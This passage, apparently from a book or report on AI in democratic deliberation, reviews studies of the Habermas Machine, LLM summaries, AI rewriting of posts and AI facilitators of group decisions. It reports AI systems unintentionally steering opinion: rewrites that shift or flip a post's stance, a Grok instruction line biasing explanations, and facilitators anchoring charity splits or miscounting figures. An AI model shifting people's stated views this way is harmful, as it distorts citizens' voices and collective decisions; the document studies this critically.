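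The measure used in São Tomé would not detect these shared influences, because it depends on differences between leaders. If every leader had pushed equally hard for the same option, the leaders would have explained none of the variation. For this reason, Humphreys and colleagues accept that their study cannot assess the total effect of leadership. If a council replaces thirty chairs with one program, and the program gives the library six extra points in every town, facilitators will explain none of the variation because they no longer differ between towns.

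## AI that summarises, rewrites and drafts for the group

A council that replaces thirty panel chairs with one program may also let the program write up the panels' conclusions. The leaders in São Tomé had that job, which may explain part of their apparent influence. A language model can write up the conclusions of a group of five or a consultation of thousands, and it can also rewrite what each person says before anyone else reads it.

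The best-studied system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which its designers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it a "caucus mediator". The participants never talk to one another; the system deals with each of them in private and then proposes a statement that they might all accept.

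### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose five residents use the machine to discuss whether the council should pay for a homeless shelter. Each has five minutes to write a short paragraph giving an opinion and usually some reasons. An LLM reads the five paragraphs and writes sixteen candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model reads each resident's paragraph and predicts how that resident would rank the sixteen statements. The software then holds a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as votes, and keeps the winning statement.

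It repeats this procedure to produce several winners, which the residents rank for themselves. Each resident then writes a private critique of the top-ranked statement. The machine drafts again, using the original opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. After another round of ranking, the residents say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one. The whole process takes about fifteen minutes per question.

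Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, an LLM that DeepMind introduced in 2022. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on the rankings those participants gave. This training favours statements that people will endorse, but does not in itself favour particular policies such as shelters or tax cuts.

The elections use the Schulze method, which counts ranked votes and always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Near-duplicate options cannot split the vote or change who wins, so the resident who beat the library by adding a larger shelter to the list would have failed here. But the software still writes all the options, as the clerk did.

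### Human mediators and a second draft

Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member at random from each to mediate. The mediators received some training, and they earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. For each question, the other five members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words against 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length.

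The machine's advantage was modest, and the human writers were amateurs. The comparison left out the critiques, so it tested only first drafts. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion and better at capturing the majority's. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the machine's and the amateurs' statements in how fairly they summarised the group or whether they included the minority's view.

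In the main experiments, participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might simply like a text more after working on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine ignored them when drafting some of the new statements. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

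### Less division, and a smaller minority

The researchers also asked participants for their position on each question before and after the process. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, as if one person had moved from the minority to the majority in one out of every five groups of five. In one set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

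Learning what other people thought does not seem to explain the rise in agreement. In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. Compared with that baseline, the machine steers groups towards agreement. A human mediator may be able to do the same, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement had beaten the machine's. None of the experiments compared the machine with a group whose members talked to one another.

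A machine that looks for agreement could get it by ignoring the minority. To check, Tessler and colleagues used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and measured where each opinion and each statement lay on a line from "no" to "yes". They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement's position. Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on this line and the minority's average 0.2. If the minority has a weight of 0.29, the statement will be at

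*0.29 × 0.2 + 0.71 × 0.8 = 0.626.*

In the experiments, the minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements, which was proportional, and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques, which was more than its share. The higher weight would move the statement in the example to 0.584.

The participants themselves, however, tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not move further towards it, so a slant in the statements probably wasn't the cause. But a council that read only the final statements would think the minority had done well, and would have to count opinions afterwards to find that it had shrunk.

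Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All the groups considered the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Opinions on Brexit did not change, but support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%.

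If slanted statements from the machine had caused these shifts, we might expect the groups with the most slanted statements to have moved furthest. The researchers found no significant sign of this and conclude that bias in the LLM did not drive the shifts. But their test compares groups with one another, so, like the measure used in São Tomé, it would miss a slant shared by every group's statements. A control group that considered the same nine questions without the machine would have been more informative.

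### Is finding agreement the same as deliberating?

Critics of the machine mostly accept these results but deny that the participants were deliberating. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that deliberation should help people work out what they want by defending their opinions to one another. The machine takes the opinions as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them. Participants work alone, and all they do is write twice and evaluate the machine's statements twice.

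He also thinks the designers misread Habermas. On his reading, Habermas holds that people who argue honestly must be open to agreement, but not that agreement is the purpose of arguing, and even calls consensus "unattainable". The machine has failed if it produces no agreement, so a group cannot use it to discover that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises related doubts about the kind of agreement such a system produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), his main worry is that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy to reach their own conclusions.

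Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, asks in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* whether the machine merely finds wording that leaves the underlying conflict unresolved. For example, all twelve members of the council panel might endorse a statement that the town should look after its most vulnerable residents while respecting taxpayers. Supporters of the shelter and of the tax cut could each take it as support for their own proposal, and the panel would be no closer to agreeing how to divide the money. Sætra adds that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another.

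In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) reply that by common ground they mean whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't believe it deeply. A group statement could therefore record that the panel agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for its next discussion. Tessler and colleagues also stress that the machine's statements are proposals, which people can criticise or reject, and that nobody should treat them as binding policy. In surveys after the original experiments, participants said they had almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt an opinion.

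This answers the charge of forcing agreement better than the charge of replacing argument. The machine can write "we are divided", but the group will see that sentence only if the second model predicts members will rank it highly. A ranking always has a winner, even when nobody likes any of the statements. On replacing argument, Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet may miss the trust and empathy that come from talking in person, though they may also speak more freely. They suggest that a human facilitator could have the machine produce drafts, then edit them before showing them to the group.

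Palomo Hernández's complaint about the choice of questions is easier to address. In the experiments, an LLM wrote the questions from 175 examples, and the researchers removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. He objects that this lets software and its designers decide what counts as a political issue. But he accepts that choosing the questions isn't really part of the machine, so a council could let residents choose their own.

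The more serious problems are in the parts that look fairest. Every participant has one vote in the simulated election, but the software casts it, so the vote is worth less to someone whose opinion the software misunderstands. Tessler and colleagues point out that LLMs may predict preferences less accurately for people who don't write in standard English, and suggest showing participants the predicted rankings so that they can correct them. They also acknowledge that the original design did nothing to ensure variety among the candidate statements beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

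### Summarising a thousand opinions

A thousand residents cannot check a group statement for missing points as easily as five can. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a machine used to write statements that very large groups will endorse might produce short, bland ones. They propose dividing the thousand into a hundred tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. But if one person at each table held the same unpopular opinion, and every table's statement left it out, the opinion of a hundred people would be lost before the second stage.

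LLMs seem to lose unusual opinions when they summarise at this scale. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions, and asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and then rate a summary. They used these ratings to train a separate model to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

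To look more closely at minority opinions, they asked two new groups of 1,000 Americans about tariffs and about how AI was changing their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. All the summarising models represented those who said "yes" less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores in the main test were 0.07 apart.

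People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unlike the others in meaning. One respondent thought tariffs would help restart conversations about race, and another used AI to ferment kombucha. The unusual opinions also scored lower for most models, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap almost disappeared. The two definitions of a minority picked out groups of people that overlapped by less than 10%.

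The gaps are small, and the judge may contribute to them. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, much higher than for any of the general-purpose LLMs but far from perfect. If it tends to give low scores to opinions phrased in an unusual or hesitant way, its scores would show a gap even for a fair summary, and splitting the opinions at random would not reveal this. Still, the pattern appeared under both definitions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours using AI in this way, accepts that LLM summaries under-represent minorities and calls for better techniques.

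### Why the two results differ

Minorities got their full share or more in the Habermas Machine's statements but less than others in the summaries. Training may be part of the reason. The summarising models were general-purpose LLMs given a set of opinions and asked to summarise them, whereas DeepMind had trained its models on the preferences of people in earlier groups. Even a small, old model with the right training predicted people's preferences better than a much larger one without it. The minority could also object to the Habermas Machine's first draft. The simulated election seems to matter too, since the 2026 paper credits it with most of the machine's success in winning endorsement.

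Group size also matters. A lone dissenter in a group of five has written one of only five paragraphs, but an unusual argument in a group of a thousand may take up a few lines out of many pages.

The two studies also define a minority differently. In the Habermas Machine study, the minority is whoever takes the less popular side of a yes-or-no question. Suppose most people support the library, and one resident supports it because it is the only warm building open when her night shift ends. She belongs to the majority by that definition, but the software that looked for unusual opinions would put her in the minority because hardly anyone else shares her reason. A statement could give the library's opponents their exact share of the text and still leave out her reason.

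The measures also differ, so the same text could pass one test and fail the other. In the earlier example, the proportional statement was at 0.626, which is 0.174 from the average majority opinion and 0.426 from the average minority one. If each person were asked how well it represented them, the minority would probably give lower scores, even though their opinion had exactly the right weight. Even the revised statement, at 0.584, is nearer to the majority. Lower scores from minorities are therefore weak evidence of unfairness when the summary has to be a compromise. They are more worrying when the summary is supposed to record everything people said, because a record can include an opinion without giving it much weight.

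### Rewriting what people say

An LLM can also influence a discussion by editing individual contributions. Many platforms offer to polish users' writing, and a council might add this feature to its consultation website to help residents who find writing difficult. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether this polishing changes the opinion a text expresses.

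Researchers gave nine LLMs short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. One task was to improve a social media post, and the other was to turn an argument into a post. The researchers instructed the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". Software scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after rewriting. The researchers excluded rewrites that switched sides, since a user would probably refuse to post them, and looked for smaller shifts in the rest.

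All the models shifted opinions in consistent directions on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts about feminism, abortion and climate change more favourable, and posts about atheism less favourable. Models from different companies had broadly similar biases, perhaps because they were trained on much the same internet text.

The rewrites that changed sides also followed a pattern. The table gives the percentage of them for Gemma and for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

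| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | Luna: for to against | Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Luna changed sides less often than Gemma on all five topics, but on the first four most of its changes went in the same direction as Gemma's.

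Some of the rewrites look more like misunderstandings than opinions. One person mocked a report of melting summer ice as "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The model rewrote the mockery as sincere alarm and replaced the hashtag with a call for climate action. It also turned a sneer at the idea of a woman over 60 as president into a tribute to experience. A model that has learned to be upbeat and polite may be bad at preserving contempt. If so, it steers the discussion whenever one side is more contemptuous than the other, even though it has no aim of helping feminism.

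The scoring software is a weakness of the study. It classified about 87% of the original posts and 90% of the arguments correctly, and it may score a cheerful tone as support. One user asked Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop emailing but promised to vote for her anyway. The rewritten version made the same request and promise more enthusiastically, and its score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. A human reader would probably see no change of opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked that the scores moved as expected when they told the models to adopt various ideologies, but they agree that human judges would be a useful addition.

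They also asked each model to write a statement about each topic, to see whether its stated opinion predicted the direction of its edits. The correlation was 0.41, so the stated opinions account for about 17% (0.41 squared) of the variation in the bias. The models spoke well of atheism, for example, but their edits shifted posts against it. A council that asks a model for its opinion of the tax cut will therefore learn little about how the model would change residents' comments on it.

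### One line of instructions

The bias in a rewriting tool may come from the model's training, which a council cannot easily change. But Tsirtsis and colleagues also found a case where most of the bias came from a single sentence in the model's instructions. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", which asks the chatbot Grok to give readers context. X has published Grok's instructions for this feature, so the researchers could reproduce the feature and alter it.

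Researchers chose 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok explained each post five times and made three claims per explanation, for a total of 1,170 claims. A different LLM then judged which side each claim supported. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. More than half of the claims about pro-life posts supported the post, and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a range from 9 to 38.

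X's instructions included four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers removed each in turn and reran the test. The third guideline told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", but to remain objective. Including it raised the gap in support by 20 points, and without it the gap was small enough to be due to chance. None of the other guidelines significantly increased the bias.

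The sentence doesn't mention abortion. Grok may have treated the pro-choice position as mainstream and looked for ways to challenge it. This is steering, but nothing in the experiment suggests that anyone at X intended it. Anyone there who has read the results, though, is now in the same position as the chair who has read the records. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only one topic, so the same sentence might favour a different side elsewhere. If a supplier told its facilitation software to question conventional wisdom, the effect on a council panel would depend on which proposal the model treated as conventional.

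### How a small bias can grow

Even a rewrite that slightly shifts the opinion in one post can matter, because other people read the post and adjust their opinions, and the software then rewrites what they say. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this process with an adapted version of Friedkin and Johnsen's standard 1990 model of social influence.

In the model, each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1. In every round it becomes a mixture of the opinion they started with and the opinions their contacts seem to hold:

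*new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion that contacts appear to hold*

The number λ measures how stubborn a person is. At 1 they would never change their opinion, and at 0 they would follow their contacts. Without AI, people see their contacts' real opinions. With it, the software changes each opinion *x* to *mx + b* before anyone else sees it. One opinion, *b ÷ (1 − m)*, passes through unchanged. The researchers call it the neutral point, and the software pulls all other opinions towards it. The effect is the same as giving everybody an extra, invisible contact who always holds that opinion.

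Suppose everyone in a town starts at 0.5 on the library, where 1 means full support. Their stubbornness is 0.2, and the software turns *x* into 0.9*x* + 0.08. The neutral point is then 0.08 ÷ 0.1 = 0.8. A single rewrite changes 0.5 into 0.53, a shift of 0.03. After the first round everyone's opinion is

*0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524.*

In the next round the software rewrites 0.524 as 0.5516, and opinions rise to about 0.541. They stop rising when a round leaves them unchanged, which means that

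*x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08) = 0.164 + 0.72x.*

This gives *x* = 0.164 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.586. Without the software, everyone would have stayed at 0.5, so the final shift is 0.086, nearly three times the effect of one rewrite.

Stubborn people are much better protected. If λ is 0.6, the same calculation gives *x* = 0.332 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.519. The final shift is then only 0.019, which is less than one rewrite's. When everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence, the general rule is:

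*final shift = shift from one rewrite × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]*

With *m* at 0.9, the network amplifies the bias if stubbornness is below about 0.47 and dampens it above that. The software would therefore have most influence on questions people have not yet thought much about, which are the questions councils have most reason to put to a panel.

The researchers also simulated the process on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, using Gemma's edits to estimate the effects of rewriting. When 60% of users let the software edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single round of rewriting. The shift was greatest when the two sides were almost equal and the software favoured the smaller one.

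Nobody has measured such an effect on a live platform. The model assumes that people take every rewritten post at face value and that adopters never stop using the software. It hardly applies to twelve residents talking in the same room, who mostly hear one another's own words. It fits an online consultation much better, and even a short one could be long enough for much of the effect to appear. In the example with a stubbornness of 0.2, opinions reach 0.554 after three rounds, by which point they have made more than 60% of their final shift.

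## AI that facilitates live discussion

Software that rewrites posts has little effect on residents who talk in the same room, but a language model can chair their conversation. Several research teams have tested models in this role, mostly with small groups of strangers who typed to one another for a few minutes.

### Dividing money among charities

The experiment closest to the council panel's task is Parisi and colleagues' study of charitable donations. They put 879 people into groups of three and let them decide how to divide $7,200 of real money. In each of three rounds, a group considered three of nine charities. Each member divided the money privately, discussed it with the group by text for five minutes, and then made a final private division. The researchers combined the final divisions and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed more closely. The participants knew this,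 so they had a reason to agree.

In the first study, 68 groups tried three facilitators in turn: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split. In the second study, 225 groups had one round with no facilitator and two with Gemini, under different instructions each time. One version summarised the discussion and was instructed not to suggest figures or introduce ideas of its own. The other looked for six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and asked a short question when it found one.

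Neither version significantly improved agreement. On a scale where 100 means all three members chose the same division, agreement rose during the discussion by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner. At least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in perfect agreement, which left little room for improvement.

However, the Global Fund for Women's share of the money was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioner, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser, than in the rounds without a facilitator. Partisan moderators at Yale shifted votes by about 20 points, but they were arguing for a side. Nobody had asked Gemini to favour or oppose any charity, so the effect, if real, is unintended steering.

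### Restated proposals as anchors

Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts to find out how this could happen. They noticed that facilitators often repeated the splits participants had proposed, including unusual ones. A number people have just heard can act as an anchor, pulling their own answers closer to it. A participant may mention an extreme split in passing, but when the facilitator repeats it in a tidy summary, it starts to look like one of the group's official options.

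One published transcript shows the process. A group in the first study was dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member suggested giving the orphans 20%. Another had given them nothing, but said he could definitely change. Gemini repeated both suggestions and asked whether the group had any reason to give the orphans something. When the first member said that giving them nothing would be fine too, Gemini proposed 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, and asked the others one by one whether they were comfortable with it. Gemini stated that split in five messages in under 90 seconds, and the orphans received nothing.

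A group with no facilitator dropped a similar suggestion. One member wanted to give nothing to the women's fund, which he found too vague. Another said they should give something to all three charities, a third mentioned that she had given the women 20%, and the first accepted that figure. A summariser might have turned his zero into a formal proposal. But the orphans' group might also have reached zero unaided, since all three members preferred animals. The transcripts show how an anchor could work but not how often one does, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

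Repeating unusual proposals is also not enough to steer groups, because unusually high and low proposals could cancel out over many groups. Repeating them would lower the women's fund's average share only if the unusual proposals about that fund were mostly low. They may have been, but Parisi and colleagues do not report how many were low.

Two of their other results fit the explanation badly. They say that the summariser was especially likely to restate splits, yet the women's fund lost less with the summariser (3.8) than with the questioner (5.5), though that difference may be due to chance. They also found larger shifts for charities on which the unfacilitated groups varied more, and suggest that unusual proposals have more influence there. But averages of widely varying numbers differ more by chance, so the same pattern would appear even if the facilitators had no effect.

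Facilitators can also introduce their own numbers. GPT-5 mini, whose short instructions did not forbid this, opened one discussion with three ready-made divisions, and one participant simply picked the second. It then kept averaging the members' figures and asking them to accept the result. One member typed "40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but GPT-5 mini counted 40% for it. Because of this mistake in a seemingly procedural calculation, its last proposal gave the rainforest 21% and aid for Sudan 45%, when the right averages were about 14% and 52%. Time ran out four seconds later, before anyone could correct it.

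### How strong is the evidence of steering?

Parisi and colleagues call their analysis of the shares exploratory. They designed the experiment to measure agreement and chose the number of groups for that purpose. They examined nine charities under two facilitators and report no correction for making 18 comparisons. If the facilitators had no effect, we would expect about one of the 18 to pass the usual 5% test by chance. But both results for the women's fund passed at the 0.1% level. Chance would produce even one such result among 18 less than 2% of the time, so the number of comparisons alone does not explain the finding.

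A more serious doubt is whether the test allowed for people sharing groups. The researchers used Welch's *t*-test, which assumes that every observation is independent, and they mention no adjustment for groups. Each charity came up once in every group, so about 75 groups, or 225 people, considered the women's fund in each condition. Members of a group had just spent five minutes agreeing with one another. If all three gave the same answer and the test counted it three times, the true margin of error would be

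*√3 ≈ 1.7*

times what the test assumed. A result exactly at the 0.1% level would then be at about the 6% level, which most researchers would not call significant. The published figure is only "below 0.1%", so the evidence may be stronger than this. And the problem disappears if the researchers tested each group's average.

The two results for the women's fund also support each other less than they seem to, because both use the unfacilitated rounds as a baseline. If those rounds included unusually many people who favored the fund, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. The private divisions before each discussion could have revealed this, but the reported comparison uses only the final divisions.

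Their example from the first study is weaker. They say that Gemini raised an animal welfare charity's share relative to "the all-human baseline", but every group in that study had a facilitator in every round. The baseline must have come from elsewhere, presumably the second study. If so, they compared people recruited separately, and chance differences in who liked animals could explain the increase.

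This evidence justifies suspicion of AI facilitators but doesn't establish that they caused the women's fund to lose 5.5 points. A new experiment could settle the question if it specified the fund as an outcome in advance and used groups rather than individuals as the unit of analysis.

### Feeling included

Participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. One wrote that the summariser "made sure everyone was heard". Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because their measurements showed no such improvement. They measured inequality by the variance in the number of messages the three members sent, which differed little between conditions. It was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the questioner. The members together sent about 15 messages per discussion without a facilitator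 and 14 with one. The summariser wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, more than the 128 its three participants wrote between them.

The evidence that the facilitator made participants feel more included is mixed. After each round, participants rated how far they had felt heard and understood on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. The evidence for inclusion comes from participants' written reasons for preferring one condition. Among those who preferred the summariser, 90 comments mentioned inclusiveness and 141 mentioned structure. Among those who preferred the questioner, 106 mentioned inclusiveness and 134 mentioned useful questions. Inclusiveness was therefore the second most common reason for liking each version, and the most common only when the two groups are combined. People seem to have credited the facilitator with including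 everyone when they compared the rounds afterwards, although they had felt just as heard and understood without it.

Counting messages may also miss some of the facilitator's effect. If a woman speaks once and the facilitator repeats her point accurately, the others may take it more seriously, and she has some reason to feel included even though she sent no more messages than before. To test this, researchers would have to measure whether quiet people's proposals had more influence on the final division.

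The claim about trust has less support. Parisi and colleagues write in their abstract that participants "reported greater trust in the process" under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the result, but the survey had no question about trust. Satisfaction with the outcome averaged 4.5 in all three conditions, and participants rated how well the group had worked together at 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one. The study does provide evidence that people preferred the facilitated rounds, and that those who cared most about the outcome were the least likely to prefer having no facilitator.

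That preference is a poor guide to what facilitators achieve. In the first study, participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least of the three models, but agreement rose most in its groups, by 27.9 points, compared with 26.2 for Gemini and 17.3 for GPT-5 mini. A council that chose software based on residents' preferences might well have rejected Claude.

### More right answers, or more agreement?

There is no correct way to divide money among charities, so Parisi and colleagues could not say whether the facilitators made decisions better or worse. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden profile task, which has a right answer. Groups of three chose among candidates for a professorship, whom the researchers had rated average, good or exceptional on ten criteria. Everybody saw the ratings on four criteria, and each member privately saw two more.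 The researchers made sure participants understood that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings and the other two candidates had three each, but each member's own information pointed to a different candidate. All three group members earned a bonus if they voted unanimously for the best candidate.

The facilitator was OpenAI's GPT-5, run with two prompts. After new messages, it used the first prompt to score how useful three actions would be at that moment: summarising, nudging a quiet member, and arguing against an emerging agreement. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it used the second prompt to write the message. In one condition the whole group saw these messages, and in another each member had a private facilitator. Neither type of facilitator had access to the candidates' ratings until somebody mentioned them.

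With each kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) voted unanimously for the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without a facilitator.

A group can fail this test in two ways, by agreeing on the wrong candidate or by not agreeing at all. Two votes out of three for candidate A count as a failure. Córdova and colleagues report that facilitated groups were also much more likely to be unanimous, whoever they chose. They express this as odds ratios of 4.11 and 4.75, which imply the following numbers of groups:

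| Vote | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous groups were right 65% of the time without a facilitator, 70% with private ones and 68% with a shared one. If the rate had stayed at 65%, the rise in unanimity alone would have produced about 24 correct groups with private facilitators and 25 with a shared one. So we would expect 9 or 10 of the 11 extra correct groups from more agreement, even without better judgment. Slightly more groups also agreed on a wrong candidate.

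The improvement still has value, because the facilitators did not push divided groups into agreeing on a candidate at random, which would have been right only a third of the time. But many of the divided groups may already have had two members in favour of candidate A, in which case persuading the third would have been enough. Counting the two-to-one votes for each candidate would show how much of the gain would remain if groups decided by majority.

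The researchers also counted the exceptional ratings that each member had seen, either privately or in the discussion, and checked whether candidate A was ahead. A was ahead for all three members in 15 of the unfacilitated groups, 12 of the groups with private facilitators and 19 of the groups with a shared one. Shared facilitation thus spread the decisive facts somewhat further. But if its groups had used their information only as well as unfacilitated groups with the same information did, about 16 or 17 of the 46 would have chosen A unanimously, instead of 26. Among the groups in which A was not ahead for any member, 1 of 8 chose A unanimously without a facilitator, compared with 6 of 11 with one. Those numbers are tiny, but a facilitator that worked only by bringing out facts would not have helped these groups.

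Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private facilitators may have helped people accept facts that went against their first choice by repeating what other members had said. The form of the summaries probably helped too, because the instructions called for a running count of each candidate's exceptional ratings, and that count determined the right answer. The shared facilitator favoured no candidate, but its instructions gave it a good deal of help in finding the best one. They also listed which criteria each member had private information about, so it could tell whom to ask.

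A council's facilitator would have neither advantage. Nobody can tell it which resident knows about the failed fire inspection, and the residents disagree about what should count in favour of a proposal. If it listed each proposal's benefits in the same way, the proposal with the longest list would look best, even to people who thought one large benefit outweighed five small ones. The increase in unanimity is the part of the result most likely to carry over to such a panel. It appeared even though one of the facilitator's three jobs was to argue against quick agreement.

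### When everybody starts with the same wrong answer

Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups to choose among three fictional cities and found that an LLM facilitator brought out more information without improving the decision. Groups with the LLM mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator, but they were no more likely to choose Eldoron, the best city. Other groups saw only a message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew, and 21% of them chose Eldoron, which was not significantly different from the share in the other groups.

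With 70 groups in each condition, the data are compatible with the LLM having done anything from lowering Eldoron's win rate by 23 points to raising it by 6. The LLM is therefore unlikely to have produced an improvement like the one in Córdova and colleagues' later experiment, where the success rate rose by 24 points.

The participants' starting opinions may explain much of the contrast. Córdova and colleagues gave each member a different favourite, so some members had to change their minds before the group could agree. Alsobay and colleagues arranged the facts so that all five members initially favoured the same wrong city, Myloria. Their groups agreed easily, with 254 of the 281 reaching a unanimous decision. A facilitator that mainly helps people agree could do little for such groups, and any extra agreement would probably have been on Myloria.

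The groups also gave some facts more weight than others. In the researchers' model, facts about Myloria were 86% more strongly related to a group's choice than facts about Eldoron. If each group had added up the advantages and disadvantages its members mentioned, Eldoron would have won in 60% of the unfacilitated groups and 63% of those with the LLM. The extra facts would therefore have changed few decisions even if the groups had counted perfectly, which they were far from doing. Alsobay and colleagues cite a similar point by Alan Dennis, who had earlier studied the Arizona meeting rooms, that giving a group information doesn't make the group think about it.

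The facilitators differed as well. Alsobay and colleagues used an older LLM, GPT-4o, which sent a message every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed one. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators. Participants rated it better than the humans at drawing out and summarising information but also more distracting, and one said that being called on by name "singled me out". The LLM kept a scoreboard of advantages and disadvantages, much as the later facilitator counted exceptional ratings, but the scoreboard could not settle the question because participants had to judge for themselves how much a city's humidity, for example, should count against it. Córdova and colleagues credit their success to better-timed messages aimed at known problems. They may be right, but the tasks, group sizes, models and measures of success also differed between the studies.

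Together, the two studies suggest that a live facilitator's effect on a group depends heavily on the opinions its members start with. A facilitator that draws out more facts might change nothing on a council panel where every resident arrives favouring the tax cut, but it might bring a panel split equally among the three proposals to a unanimous vote.

### A neutral partner before the discussion

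A facilitator can also prepare people for a discussion and then stay out of it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* describes an experiment in which 1,173 Americans read a short briefing on one of three policies: requiring people on Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to work or study; letting police use live facial recognition; or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. A third of them then spent seven minutes chatting privately with an AI that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent would argue. Another third answered similar questions in writing without the AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy in groups of three for ten minutes with no AI present.

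The researchers scored each message for features such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for common ground. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and about 62% of them did better than the typical video group. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed, with no clear gain in groups whose members were all on the same side. Writing alone did not help significantly.

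Google's Gemma 4, the same model that had chatted with the participants, also did the scoring. People may pick up a chatbot's way of arguing, and a model may give high marks to arguments that resemble its own. The researchers compared Gemma's scores with those of a second model, finding a correlation of 0.88 for whole groups, and with those of human raters, finding a correlation of 0.70 for a sample of 89 relevant messages. These checks make it unlikely that the scores are meaningless, but there could still be a small bias in favour of people who had chatted with Gemma.

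The instructions required strict neutrality, but people who talked to the AI still changed their opinions more before the discussion. Their positions moved by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.30 for those who wrote alone and 0.24 for those who watched the video. About 14% of those who talked to the AI switched between supporting the policy, opposing it and being neutral, roughly twice the proportion in either other condition.

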